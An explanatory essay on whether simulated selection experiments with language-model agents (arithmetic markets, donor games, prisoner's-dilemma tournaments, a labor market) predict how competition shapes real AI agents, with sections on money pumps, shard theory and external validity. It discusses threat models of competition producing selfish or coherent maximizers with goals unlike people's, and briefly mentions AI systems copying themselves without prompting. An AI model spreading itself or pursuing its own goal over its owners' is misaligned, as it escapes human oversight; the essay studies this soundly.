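# Can Simulated Selection Experiments Predict How AI Agents Will Compete in Real Economies?

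## Why might competition turn AI agents into coherent maximizers, and why look to simulations?

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps with little supervision, using the result of each action to choose the next. Most current agents run on a large language model. A business that deploys an agent gives the model a system prompt (standing instructions it receives before any task), tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and sometimes a memory. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore behave quite differently.

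As companies hand more of their buying, selling and programming to AI agents, the agents will compete for customers and money, and their owners will keep the ones that do well. Some AI safety researchers infer that this competition will push agents toward becoming coherent maximizers, which are agents whose choices across all situations fit a single consistent goal. If that goal differed from what people want, a capable maximizer would pursue that goal instead wherever it acted. Support for the inference comes partly from theory and partly from selection experiments, which are simulations where agents vary and pass on their traits, and the rules keep, copy or remove each agent according to how well it does.

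### What selection needs

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) takes three requirements for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, heredity and differential propagation. None of them requires DNA. For example, a firm might have variation in the agents that handle its refunds, with one prompted to check every claim against the order history and another to settle quickly. If the quick agent costs less over a month, the firm might switch off the careful one and install the quick one, with small edits, in three more departments, which is differential propagation. The copies have nearly the same prompt and so behave much like the original, which is heredity. If thousands of firms do this every month, the population of agents changes even though no single agent has learned anything.

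The fitness function is the rule that determines, from an agent's behavior, how many copies of it there are in the next round. For the refund agents, it is roughly the firm's monthly cost report. No agent has to know the rule. In the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, the agents never learned how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt, but their behavior still moved toward what the market paid for. Selection can also happen without bankruptcy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users of AI assistants who compare themselves with random peers. The better a peer has done, the more likely a user is to copy that peer's set-up, so weak set-ups lose users.

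Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that companies and states will unintentionally supply all the conditions for natural selection. Users adapt agents to different tasks, and corporations with less capable designs copy more capable ones. The pace of change depends on the number of generations rather than years, so change could come quickly wherever software replaces software in minutes. Hendrycks predicts that the most influential agents will be selfish, meaning that they spread their own designs at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. This is a separate prediction from coherence, because a selfish agent could have inconsistent habits that happen to spread, and a coherent agent could have a goal that suits its owner perfectly.

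### The money pump

An agent is coherent when a single ranking of outcomes could account for all its choices. The money pump is the usual way to show how incoherence can make an agent lose money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Johan Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates it with a dean who offers a candidate three job contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because A brings more prestige for slightly less money, and B to C for the same reason, but prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. A candidate who holds A will pay the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate then has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

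No set of numbers can represent these preferences. It would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and then u(A) would be greater than itself. An agent without this fault, and without a few related ones, fits expected utility theory. The theory gives each final outcome o a number u(o), its utility. The agent then likes a prospect X at least as much as a prospect Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

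where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X. Formally, a coherent maximizer is an agent that maximizes this sum, for one function u, in every situation it meets. Theorists dispute how much of this the pumps really establish, and the title of one essay, *there are no coherence theorems*, gives a fair idea of how sharply.

A candidate who knows the whole sequence of offers can avoid the dean's simple scheme. Anyone holding B will pay to get A back, so giving up C for B means ending up with A minus a fee. The candidate prefers C to that, and so takes C and stops. Gustafsson repairs the money pump by reordering the offers. The candidate again holds A, and the dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for good in return for a small fee. A candidate who declines may swap A for B, and one who declines that too may swap A for C. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where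 they would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus a fee, and they would pay the fee. So even a far-sighted agent pays for something it could have kept for free, provided someone arranges the offers in that order.

An agent can lose goods in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, describes a trader called Alice in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade, whatever an orange is worth to her. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy does strictly better.

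### Coherent choices and single goals

Different internal processes could lead an agent to avoid such losses. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. If no reallocation of Robert's spending would save more people, an observer can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, even if Robert never thinks of one. If he accepts every option costing less than $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000, and never encounters one in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

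Conversely, an agent can behave in ways that look coherent even when its preferences are inconsistent. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an assistant that signs its user up for a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. One can always invent a goal that these choices serve, such as agreeing to things. But if the assistant cares about good memberships and money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. Grace also compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy where they are, while the couple in the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect them to be in different places by evening.

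Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed for human beings, explains how a mind could have no single goal. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes values as influences on decisions that past rewards have formed and particular contexts activate. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), extends the account to AI systems that learn by reward. It gives the example of a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue by luck. The sugar strengthens the mental steps that came just before it, and in time the sight of a red disk prompts him to reach. On this account, an adult has many such motives, some sophisticated enough to bargain with one another. These motives may act together to keep another one weak, as when a graduate turns down a lucrative law school for fear of becoming more of an egotist there, a choice that would be odd for someone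 with one fixed goal.

A shard-like agent is driven by several learned, context-dependent motives that no single goal sums up. If we see only a few of its choices, we may be unable to tell it from a coherent maximizer. The difference would show when its motives conflicted in a new situation.

### From waste to selection

A money pump shows that incoherence can cost an agent money, but not that competition will remove incoherent agents. Udell sketches an argument for the second claim in *Agency and Coherence*, a short essay he labels "spitballing".

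In a hypothetical population of replicators, each has a random set of reflexes that turn one local situation into another. Nothing makes the reflexes consistent, so most sets are not. Some replicators turn X into Y, Y into Z and Z back into X. Others reach a state by a roundabout series of steps when a different series would have got there more reliably. A few, by luck, never double back, so they reach some situation more often than the others do. Selection favors the reflexes that consistently lead to that situation, but only when it helps the replicator survive or multiply.

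In a lifeless environment, incoherent agents run into traps only by chance. Once coherent agents are common, incoherent ones also face rivals that look for their preference cycles and exploit them, as the dean does. Udell contrasts this with ordinary machine learning, where a model mostly trains alone and faces weaker pressure toward coherence. On this reasoning, a market full of agents should push them toward coherence more strongly than a training run does.

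A reader's comment under the essay points out that coherence may take extra time. Suppose an agent that never errs and needs 1 unit of time per step races one that errs on 1% of steps but needs only 0.99 units. The sloppier agent wins whenever it makes no errors. The chance of that over n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which stays above one half up to 68 steps, so selection would favor the sloppier agent on short tasks. The commenter adds that this calculation no longer holds once a coherent agent is around to exploit the errors, but such an agent has to evolve first.

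Grace separates three routes by which the cost of incoherence could change real systems:

1. The agent notices that its preferences conflict and reforms them.
2. The process that produces agents, whether deliberate design or selection for success, favors more coherent ones.
3. Coherent agents beat incoherent ones in direct competition.

Market selection belongs to the second and third routes. Grace works out mainly the first and expects the others to be similar, but admits to not having thought them through. Grace infers only a force toward coherence, and probably toward goal-directed behavior, because an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it changes the world less than one that works consistently in one direction. Nobody knows how strong the force is, and it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

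Critics who lean toward shard theory add that evolution selected only for reproduction, yet produced animals that value play, friendship and safety for their own sake. Since such a long process of selection left many motives in place, they see little reason to expect machine learning or markets to produce a single goal. They argue that an agent can learn to avoid a series of trades that leaves it back where it started with less money, and still keep all its motives. It also might not want to become a maximizer, because it would then pursue a goal that serves few of its present motives. Defenders of coherence reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice the conflicts among its motives and resolve them to get more of what it wants, or else build a successor without those conflicts.

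Some views fall between these two positions. *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) treats coherence results as claims about what evolution, training or profitability will select, and cites one that applies to agents with internal states. In that result, the agent that survives selection is a kind of committee with several utility functions, which never passes up a change that would serve one of them without setting back the others. Udell, who has written for both sides, suggests that shards are what a utility function looks like in a mind too small to hold one, and that shards that bargained perfectly would act roughly like a maximizer of some blend of their values.

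### Why people turn to simulations

Watching the market will not settle this soon, because competition among deployed agents is young and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. Specialists also disagree about how far evolution among AI systems has progressed. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks warnings of a dangerous Darwinian regime overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to AI systems that have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability and that developers' secrecy makes any timescale uncertain.

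In a simulation, a researcher can run the same market ten times, run it ten more times with selection switched off, and compare the results. Microbiologists have long studied evolution this way, in one case following bacteria for 10,000 generations. Pilgrim and colleagues adopted the method because they thought most warnings about evolving AI had stayed abstract.

It is difficult to generalize from a simulated market to a real one. External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds for other agents, treatments, outcomes or settings. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) credits this fourfold division to the methodologists Cook, Campbell and Shadish. External validity depends on the question as well as the result. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) points out that one laboratory study can be sound evidence about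 one outcome and poor evidence about another.

Five features of selection experiments make it doubtful that their results apply to real economies, though some kinds of claim may transfer better than others. The fitness function usually stays fixed, while in a real economy customers, rivals and regulators keep changing what is profitable. Runs are short, 25 rounds in the market of Pilgrim and colleagues, so a trait may still be changing when the experiment stops. Populations are small, 20 agents in the same market, so luck alone can decide whose descendants take over. The set of possible actions is closed, so an agent that can only answer arithmetic questions cannot invent a new product or a new kind of fraud. And the experimenter chooses the task, the payments and the way prompts mutate, any of which can build in the result.

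## How do these experiments work, and has any of them measured coherence?

The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues is a good example to follow because it is about as simple as a selection experiment can be. Twenty agents sell answers to arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, they all face the same question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new five-digit numbers every time. The agents all run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts. To start a run, the researchers have the model produce twenty rewritten versions of a plain prompt that tells the agent to answer arithmetic questions and submit a number.

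### Two markets

Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer also brings a fine of 500. An agent that is right with probability p can therefore expect to make

100 − 500(1 − p) = 500p − 400

units a round, which is positive only if it is right more than 80% of the time. In the token market, mistakes cost nothing, but the agent pays 1 unit for every token it writes (a token is a word or part of a word). It loses money whenever it writes more than 100.

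An agent goes bankrupt and leaves the market when its balance drops below zero. The program then picks one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and the model rewrites that survivor's prompt for a newcomer. The newcomer starts with 1,000 units and inherits only the rewritten prompt.

The researchers ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, with no payments at all. The averages moved as follows between the first round and the last:

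| Condition | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Under the payment rules, the average agent initially lost a little over 200 units a round in each market. By round 25 it was making about 70 a round in the accuracy market but still losing about 60 in the token market, so selection in the token market was further from complete when the experiment stopped.

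The inherited prompts are in ordinary English, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market include advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market include "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended by copying from a single ancestor.

### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell in the token market, even though nobody there paid for wrong answers, because it is tied to token use. A language model that writes out the steps of a long multiplication gets it right more often than one that answers at once. Across the 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was almost as high in the neutral condition (0.78), so it comes from the model and not from selection. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection on one also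 changes the other.

A market might spread coherent agents even if nobody pays for coherence, as long as coherence happens to accompany something customers do pay for. It might equally well remove them, because if an agent needs long reasoning to keep its choices consistent, a market that charges by the token would select against consistency, just as this one selected against correct arithmetic.

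The agents cannot have been strategizing, because they had no information about the market's rules, no memory of earlier rounds, no feedback and no way to communicate. The model that rewrote the prompts was given no information about the payments either. No agent in the token market was trying to save money, but the population changed as though someone were cutting costs. An observer who saw only the final population might well think the agents had that aim. A surviving population that behaves as if it had a goal is therefore weak evidence that its members have one.

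### What the neutral condition guards against

Prompts can change over the generations for reasons unrelated to their success. Suppose a model asked to vary a prompt tends to add advice about working carefully. Accuracy will then rise with each round of copying, regardless of which prompts survive. This is mutation bias, and a researcher who compares only the first and last rounds will mistake it for selection.

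In the neutral condition, the program removes two agents at random each round and replaces them with rewritten copies of other agents, also picked at random. Prompts still vary and agents still inherit them, but performance doesn't affect which agents are removed or copied. Any change must therefore come from mutation bias or from drift, which is random change in a population's make-up.

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%. The p-value for this change was 0.039, below the usual 0.05 threshold, but it rose to 0.117 after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the twelve tests they ran. They therefore report no significant change, though they add that they cannot rule out some mutation bias. Their caution seems right, because a rise of 29 percentage points is large and ten runs give a test little power to confirm it.

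If the rise is real, it changes how much of each result selection can explain. Accuracy in the accuracy market rose by 57 points but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition. That gap is still significant (p = 0.041 after correction), so selection did raise accuracy, though perhaps by half as much as the raw increase. The evidence that selection raised token use is weaker. The accuracy market ended at 443 tokens and the neutral condition at 383, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.212). In the token market, a bias toward careful prompts would have worked against selection. Accuracy there fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the neutral condition.

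The neutral condition is also an imperfect match for the accuracy market. It replaced two agents a round, while the accuracy market replaced 0.74 on average. Prompts in the neutral condition were therefore rewritten more, so it probably overstates how much mutation bias contributed in the accuracy market.

Pilgrim and colleagues present their result as one set of conditions sufficient for AI agents to evolve. They used a single model, and they adjusted the mutation instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot before the main experiment.

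### Games of cooperation

Most selection experiments with language models test whether agents will cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used the donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in random pairs for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent, the donor, decides how much to give, and the other receives double that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units. No two agents meet twice, so a generous agent can gain only through its reputation. Donors see what their partner gave in the previous round, and a little of what earlier partners gave.

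After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write modified strategies for themselves. The researchers repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it showed no reliable trend, and in several runs it rose and then fell sharply.

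Even the Claude result depended on how a run began. In the two runs where cooperation failed, first-generation agents gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their units. In the three where it succeeded, they gave 50%, 53% and 54%. The researchers suspect there is a threshold below which agents end up giving each other little, but five runs are weak evidence for one.

The experiment had no neutral condition, a problem Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read. In the best GPT-4o run, they were often less generous. Mutation bias would produce this pattern. The researchers also saw signs that generous Claude agents were more likely to survive, but called the effect quite weak. In a conference abstract of the same title, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) attributed Claude's success to its generous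 start and the survival of generous agents, without mentioning mutation bias. The longer version supports a more cautious reading, in which Claude's way of rewriting advice may have contributed as much to its success as selection did.

Unlike the arithmetic sellers, these agents had a prompt that gave them the goal of maximizing their units and told them that the best half would survive. They could plan for survival, so the experiment mixes selection with deliberate strategy.

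The other common game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI and Google in tournaments against ten classic hand-written strategies, with two copies of each contestant and 24 agents in all. After each of the first four phases, they recalculated how many copies each contestant would have in the next:

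new copies = old copies × (own score per move ÷ average score per move)²

They then rounded the results and adjusted the total back to 24.

The outcome depended heavily on how long a match was likely to last. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Google's Gemini cooperated 2.2% of the time and grew from 2 agents to 16. OpenAI's model cooperated 95.7% of the time and was extinct by the third phase. When the chance was 25%, the tournament with the more advanced models ended as it began, with two copies of each agent.

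Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret that stability as a balance between cooperative and exploitative strategies, but the rounding rule could explain it more simply. A contestant with two copies gains a third only if the formula gives at least 2.5, which takes a score about 12% above average, and loses one only if its score is more than about 13% below average. Smaller differences in success don't change its number of copies, however many phases the tournament lasts. The researchers also ran each condition only once, so the results don't show how often Gemini would win if the tournament were repeated.

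### Selecting attitudes

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, studied the same game differently. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 complete strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), then turned the strategies into code. Agents with these attitudes competed in a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in small populations. At each step, all agents play one another, and the program copies one agent, chosen with a probability proportional to its score. The copy replaces an agent picked at random. This continues until only one attitude is left. There is no mutation, so an attitude that dies out cannot return.

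This design has a built-in baseline. If scores made no difference, each original agent would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole final population, so an attitude that starts with 4 of the 12 agents would take over in 4/12, or 33%, of runs. A rate well above or below that is the result of selection.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models and three styles of prompt, running the process 500 times for each combination. Cooperation was the most common winner in 10 of the 12 combinations, but this result is weaker than it looks because cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically toward each other. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, each won about 49% of the 500 runs, with neutral strategies winning 4 more than cooperative ones. The evidence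 that aggression fails is stronger, since aggressive agents won between 2% and 27% of runs, below the 33% baseline in every combination.

That result was weaker when agents made errors, with each move having a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite. Aggression did better with errors in all 12 combinations, and it won between 52% and 77% of runs that began with 8 aggressive agents out of 12, against a baseline of 67%.

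In *Not a Monolith*, a follow-up on four Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a single model, GPT-5.4 Mini, to translate all the strategies into code, so that differences in coding skill would not distort the comparison. Changing the translator, an incidental part of the set-up, raised the number of combinations in which cooperation was the most common winner from 6 of 12 to 9. Aggression again stayed below its baseline throughout. Under the standard prompt, it won between 1% of runs (Qwen3-Max) and 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro).

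None of these attitude experiments could have selected for coherence within an attitude. An aggressive agent, for example, draws one of the 25 aggressive strategies at random for every match instead of keeping one of its own. Willis and colleagues chose this design to keep selection from acting on individual strategies, so a strategy that played more consistently than the others could not spread.

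### A labor market and two older methods

A simulated job market comes closer to testing the skills people associate with capable maximizers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) introduces AI-Work, in which agents either bid for jobs or skip a round of income to train a skill. Clients weigh an agent's price against its reputation, and nobody can observe an agent's skill directly. In one experiment, eight language models competed for 100 rounds, and their market shares ranged from 3.7% to 15%.

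Chiu and colleagues had a language model grade the agents' written reasoning on three abilities: metacognition (judging one's own skills accurately), awareness of rivals, and planning over many rounds. Agents that scored higher on any of the three tended to earn more, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.74. To test whether the abilities caused the higher earnings, the researchers wrote a prompt that led agents through all three before they acted. Agents with this prompt took 14.3% of the market on average, against 9.7% for agents on the same model with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Prompting for any one ability alone also raised market share. Prompts of similar length that divided the reasoning in irrelevant ways did not help.

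No agent in AI-Work leaves the market or gets copied, so it is not strictly a selection experiment, but it does suggest what owners would copy if they kept the highest earners. Chiu and colleagues call successful agents' policies "coherent", meaning that the agents stick to a plan, such as training now to win better jobs later. An agent can do that even if its preferences don't form a consistent ranking.

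Engineers used selection among AI systems before language models became common. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many networks side by side, each with different settings, such as learning speed. Periodically, a network that was doing badly copied the settings and learned weights of a better one, changed the settings slightly, and went on training. The method compared networks on whichever score the engineers wanted to raise, such as points in a video game or translation quality. The researchers call it "inherently greedy" because it favors the networks that are doing best at the moment.

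DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft II, in a league of competing agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how the main agents were trained to win as often as possible against a changing mixture of opponents. Other agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The league regularly added frozen copies of its members as future opponents and grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. Most of the improvement came from each agent's own training, so the league resembles an arms race more than a population in which winners replace losers.

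### What the experiments measured

The table sets out what each design passes on, what it rewards and what its authors recorded.

| Experiment | What agents inherit | What success depends on | Main traits measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompt | Profit | Accuracy, token use |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Survivors' written strategies | Final wealth | Wealth, generosity |
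| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Model or fixed strategy | Points per move | Numbers of copies, cooperation |
| Willis and colleagues | Attitude | Total points | Winning attitude |
| Chiu and colleagues | Nothing | Earnings from jobs | Market share, reasoning skills |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Weights and settings | Task score | Task score |
| Vinyals and colleagues | Weights | Games won | Playing strength |

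The last column does not include coherence. Nobody appears to have published a selection experiment on AI agents that measures how consistent their preferences are or whether a single goal explains their choices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, which uses a much larger population, measures cooperation and welfare. Pilgrim and colleagues review related studies of deception, price collusion and harmful behavior. Biologists' experiments on living populations, a separate literature, may contain closer parallels.

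Profit, which researchers did measure, is a poor guide to coherence. An agent that lost $60 to a scheme like the dean's once in every thousand jobs would lose an average of only 6 cents per job, which it could easily make up by being slightly faster or cheaper. And a perfectly coherent agent will go bankrupt if its only goal is something customers don't pay for. Coherence is hardly at issue in the arithmetic market, because its agents never choose between goods.

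Win rates have a different weakness because they depend on the opponents. In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. All three players may want only to win, so this cycle isn't evidence of circular preferences like the candidate's. A money pump works by repeated exploitation, but Vinyals and colleagues note that testing AlphaStar through anonymous accounts did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit it in repeated play. A game that rewards only winning also gives an agent little opportunity to reveal a second motive.

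Planning skill concerns how well an agent pursues an aim, and an agent may have several. A person can plan both a career and a family life carefully without a settled view of which should give way when they clash, and a grader who read those plans would still score them highly. In several of the experiments, the researchers also supplied the aim by telling agents to maximize their points or units. An agent that pursues that aim throughout a tournament has shown that it can follow an instruction, but not what it would do without one.

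Even detailed behavioral records from the prisoner's dilemma tournaments are little help in judging coherence. Gemini's cooperation rate ranged from 2.2% to 92.5% across conditions, while that of OpenAI's models stayed between 80% and 96%. The steadier rate does not show that OpenAI's models are more coherent, because an agent that cares only about points should defect more as matches get shorter, while an agent that values cooperation for its own sake should not. Both records are consistent with a single goal, but several separate habits could also have produced either one.

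A direct test of coherence would be fairly easy to add to these experiments. Researchers could offer each agent a choice between every pair from a set of options, such as contracts that differ in pay, risk and delay, and count how often its choices go in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A). For any three options, two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circles, so an agent that chose at random would produce circles a quarter of the time, and one with a strict, consistent ranking would produce none. If circles became rarer in a market than in a matching neutral condition, selection would be favoring consistency there.

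Even that would cover only one kind of situation. An agent might rank contracts consistently but weigh money against delay quite differently when it handles refunds. To test whether an agent has a single goal, researchers would have to estimate its priorities from its choices in one task and check whether those priorities predict its choices in another, especially where its possible motives conflict.

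## What would justify carrying a result from a simulation to a real market?

Suppose researchers found that selection made circular choices rarer in a simulated market. Whether that finding carries over to a real market depends partly on how much we want to conclude from it. People draw at least five kinds of conclusion from selection experiments, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
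|---|---|---|
| Existence | Selection in a market can make AI agents more coherent. | One set of conditions where it happens, and a neutral condition to rule out drift and mutation bias |
| Direction | Competition in online retail pushes agents toward coherence. | The same sign across a range of conditions that includes those of online retail |
| Ranking | Competition on price favors coherence more than competition on reputation does. | A comparison of both in one set-up, and grounds for thinking that the real market keeps the order |
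| Size | Five years of competition will halve the rate of circular choices. | An estimate for each relevant condition, and data on how common each condition is in the real market |
| Endpoint | Only coherent maximizers will be left. | Grounds for thinking that the pressure persists as the population changes, and that no other kind of agent can hold on |

A large effect doesn't establish an endpoint claim. Selection might cut circular choices from 20% to 5% and then stop because the remaining ones cost agents too little to matter, in which case the direction claim would be true but the endpoint claim would be false. A ranking can also be right when the direction is wrong, since price competition and reputation might both make agents less coherent, but at different rates. An existence claim is enough to warn that competition could produce coherent maximizers, but forecasting that it will requires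 an endpoint claim.

### Agents, rules, traits and markets

In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) state the assumption required for each of four dimensions of external validity: units, treatments, outcomes and contexts. They also ask researchers to name a target, because no experiment is valid everywhere. "Real economies" is too vague a target to check a result against, but "agents that handle refunds for online shops" is specific enough.

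The units in a selection experiment are agents, and twenty copies of one model are a convenience sample, like the undergraduates in many psychology experiments. A result from them carries over to a real market if, after the researcher has adjusted for the measured differences between the sample and the market's agents, the remaining differences don't affect how agents respond to selection. In the donor game, Claude and GPT-4o populations moved in opposite directions, which suggests that models respond differently and that the choice of sample therefore matters.

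In a simulated selection experiment, the treatment is the selection rule. Egami and Hartman discuss a field experiment in Miami, where a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. An organization that repeats the program with less skilled canvassers delivers a different treatment. Similarly, a simulation that removes every agent with a negative balance applies a different rule from a manager who replaces an agent when its contract runs out. To carry the result over, we have to assume that both rules have the same average effect.

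The outcome is the trait that researchers measure. In an experiment in Zimbabwe on whether fear deters dissent, the researcher could not ethically measure attendance at opposition meetings, so she asked hypothetical questions and recorded whether people would wear a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. Counting circular choices between contracts is a similar stand-in. People worried about maximizers want to know what an agent does when it has money and access to real systems, and its answers to a questionnaire about contracts may be a poor guide to how it would act.

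The same agents under the same selection rule might evolve differently in a market where fraud is common or regulation is strict. Carrying a result over to a real market therefore requires assuming that the market affects the result only through conditions the researchers have measured. Randomization can't guarantee this, so the researchers have to defend the assumption with knowledge of the markets.

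Researchers can adjust for differences in agents and markets after an experiment if they measured the right things. Differences in rules and traits are much harder to correct later, so Egami and Hartman advise designing the experiment's treatment and outcome to be as similar as possible to those in the target market. Where that is impossible, they suggest predicting only the direction of an effect, not its size.

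To test whether an effect would have the same direction in a real market, researchers vary the experiment, for example by using several models, removal rules and simulated markets. This assumes that the real effect lies between the smallest and largest effects in the experiments. If it does, and all the experimental effects are positive, the real effect must be positive too. The experiments should therefore include one simulated market that is less favorable to coherence than any real one and another that is more favorable.

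Requiring a significant result in every variation can be too strict, so Egami and Hartman adapt a test that counts how many effects are positive. With K variations, the test sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the r-th one by (K − r + 1). An adjusted value may not be lower than the one before it. For example, if five simulated markets had hypothetical p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3, the adjusted values would be 0.005, 0.016, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.3. The fourth value would be good evidence that selection favors coherence in at least four of the five markets. But this would do little to justify carrying the result to a real market if the fifth simulated market were the one most like it.

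Comparing separate experiments is riskier. According to *Sign congruence, external validity and replication* (2024), replication can mislead people about external validity unless the studies have essentially the same design. The existing experiments on cooperation differ in their models, games and selection rules, so if two of them produce conflicting results, we can't tell which difference caused the conflict.

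### Reweighting a result

A claim about the size of an effect needs a way to turn a result in one population into a forecast for another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is possible. They complain that the literature mostly lists threats, or things that might go wrong. Short runs and small populations are examples. Researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats makes them look prudent, while stating the assumptions under which a result carries over invites criticism.

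Their first example is a medical trial in Los Angeles that measured the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, we can forecast the effect in New York by weighting each age group's result by its share of New York's population:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The term do(x) means that someone imposes the treatment, as in an experiment, instead of observing who takes it. The asterisk marks the target population, New York.

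The same sum works for a market. In this invented example, some encounters involve an exploiter, meaning a trader who looks for circular preferences and profits from them as the dean did. A coherent agent earns 10 points more than an incoherent one when an exploiter is present. It earns 2 points less when there is none, because it spends time checking its choices. If exploiters are present in a share q of encounters, the average advantage of coherence is

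10q − 2(1 − q) = 12q − 2.

In a simulation where 80% of encounters involve exploiters, coherence gains 7.6 points on average. In a real market where the share is 20%, it gains only 0.4 points, and at 10% it loses 0.8, so selection there would favor incoherent agents. The sign changes at one encounter in six. Below that share, a forecast based on the simulation's average would get the direction of selection wrong, even if the simulation had perfectly measured the effect of coherence both with and without exploiters.

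The forecast assumes that the 10 and the 2 are the same in the real market. They might differ if, for example, real exploiters are more skillful or courts make them return the money. The simulation must also have included both kinds of encounter. If exploiters were always present, it would show the 10 but not the loss of 2.

Reweighting by the wrong condition can also make the forecast wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles researchers recorded people's language skills, which correlate with age, instead of age itself. New Yorkers with the same skills might be much older or younger, so they could respond differently. In a real market, exploiters may be hard to spot, so a researcher might use customer complaints as a proxy. If complaints accompany exploitation in the simulation but mostly concern late deliveries in the real market, weighting by complaints will give the wrong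 answer.

A harder problem arises when the treatment changes the condition itself. Exploiters depend on incoherent agents, so some may give up as coherent agents spread. Suppose the exploiters' share starts at 20%, which gives coherent agents a slight advantage. As coherent agents multiply, the exploiters' share falls, and once it reaches one in six the advantage is gone. The market could then settle with both coherent and incoherent agents. The correct weights are the shares that exploiters would have after coherence spreads, which nobody can observe in today's market. So even a true claim about the current direction of selection does not support a claim about its endpoint.

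### The extrapolator's circle

Reweighting corrects for how common a condition is, but the same condition may also have different effects in different markets. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the example of supplementary teaching, which might help pupils in one population and harm them in another, where classmates look down on those who need it. Adjusting for the number of pupils who receive the teaching would not correct a forecast carried from the first population to the second.

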